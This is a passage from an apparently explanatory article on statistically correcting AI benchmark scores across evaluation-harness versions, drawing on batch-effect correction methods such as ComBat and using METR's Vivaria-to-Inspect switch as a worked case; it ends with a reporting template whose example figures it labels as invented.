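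METR's move from Vivaria to Inspect shows how useful this test is. The four anchors other than Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggest that Inspect shortens time horizons by 15%. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was 122 minutes on Vivaria, so the correction predicts 104 minutes on Inspect. The measured horizon was 164 minutes, which is closer to the uncorrected 122 than to the prediction.

Across the five anchors, the correction also raises the typical error, from about 28% to 35%, so METR was right not to multiply its old horizons by an average factor.

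If several anchors come from one developer, the evaluator should also try leaving them all out together. Otherwise, the developer's remaining models can make the prediction look more accurate than it would be for an unfamiliar model.

### A known difference

A correction can pass all three tests and still remove real progress, so the last test uses a difference the evaluator already knows. The evaluator takes two checkpoints that both ran on the new harness, replaces one of their scores with the corrected score from the old harness, and checks whether the correction preserves the difference between the checkpoints. The average correction failed this test on Cursor's data when the harness affected some models more than others, giving a gap of 11.1 points instead of the real 6.0.

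If no such pair exists, the evaluator can add an artificial difference, as Beer and colleagues did with their simulated patients, and check how much of it remains after the correction. The difference should be between checkpoints from before the upgrade and checkpoints from after it, since the correction is most likely to remove differences of that kind.

A smaller gap after the correction doesn't show whether the correction worked. Hu and colleagues note that when batch and biology are closely linked, a good correction may reduce the apparent biological effect, because part of that effect came from the scanner. To judge the correction, the evaluator has to know the real size of the difference from some other source.

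### Why "no remaining batch effect" proves little

Many papers on correction methods report finding no batch effect after correction, but a correction that erases real differences also passes this check. If the models tested on the new harness were better, the correction that erased the most of their real advantage would show the smallest remaining batch effect.

Researchers sometimes test a correction by training a program to guess which scanner produced a measurement, and count wrong guesses as success. Even a perfect correction could fail this test. Hu and colleagues explain that if one scanner's patients were older, a correction that preserves the effects of age will leave differences the program can use to identify the scanner. Likewise, if newer models ran mostly on the newer harness, a program should still be able to guess the harness from their higher scores.

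Tests that adjust for age or release date avoid this only if they model the shape of the trend correctly. They often use the same equation as the correction, so they share its mistakes. Finding a remaining batch effect is still useful, since it shows that something went wrong.

### What to report

Nygaard and colleagues looked at some of the papers that cite ComBat. Most of these papers described the correction in one or two sentences, and many left out the batch labels or whether covariates were used. Readers can't judge a corrected score from so little information. The template below is only slightly longer. Its example is invented and assumes that each raw score has a standard error of 2 points.

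| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Raw scores, with harness versions | A: 60 on version 1. B: 70 on version 2 |
| What the score estimates | Success rate on these 300 tasks |
| Evidence linking the versions | Six anchor checkpoints from four developers |
| Method | Average difference between the anchors' scores, with no covariates |
| Estimated harness effect | +4 points (95% interval −1 to +9) |
| Corrected score | A: 64 on version 2's scale |
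| Difference between B and A | +6 points (95% interval −1 to +13) |
| Tests | Random numbers: 5% false positives. Imaginary upgrades: effects within 2 points. Held-out anchors: typical error 5 points. Known difference of 8 points: 7 after correction |

The second row is there because a score can describe either the exact tasks in the benchmark or the wider class of tasks they represent. NIST, the US standards agency that published Keller and colleagues' report, advises evaluators to state which one they mean. A score for the wider class needs a wider interval, because a different sample of tasks would have given a different score.

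Charts should show the raw scores beside the corrected ones and mark the harness upgrade. The evaluator should publish every run's result and harness version so that anyone who doubts the correction can fit a joint model instead.
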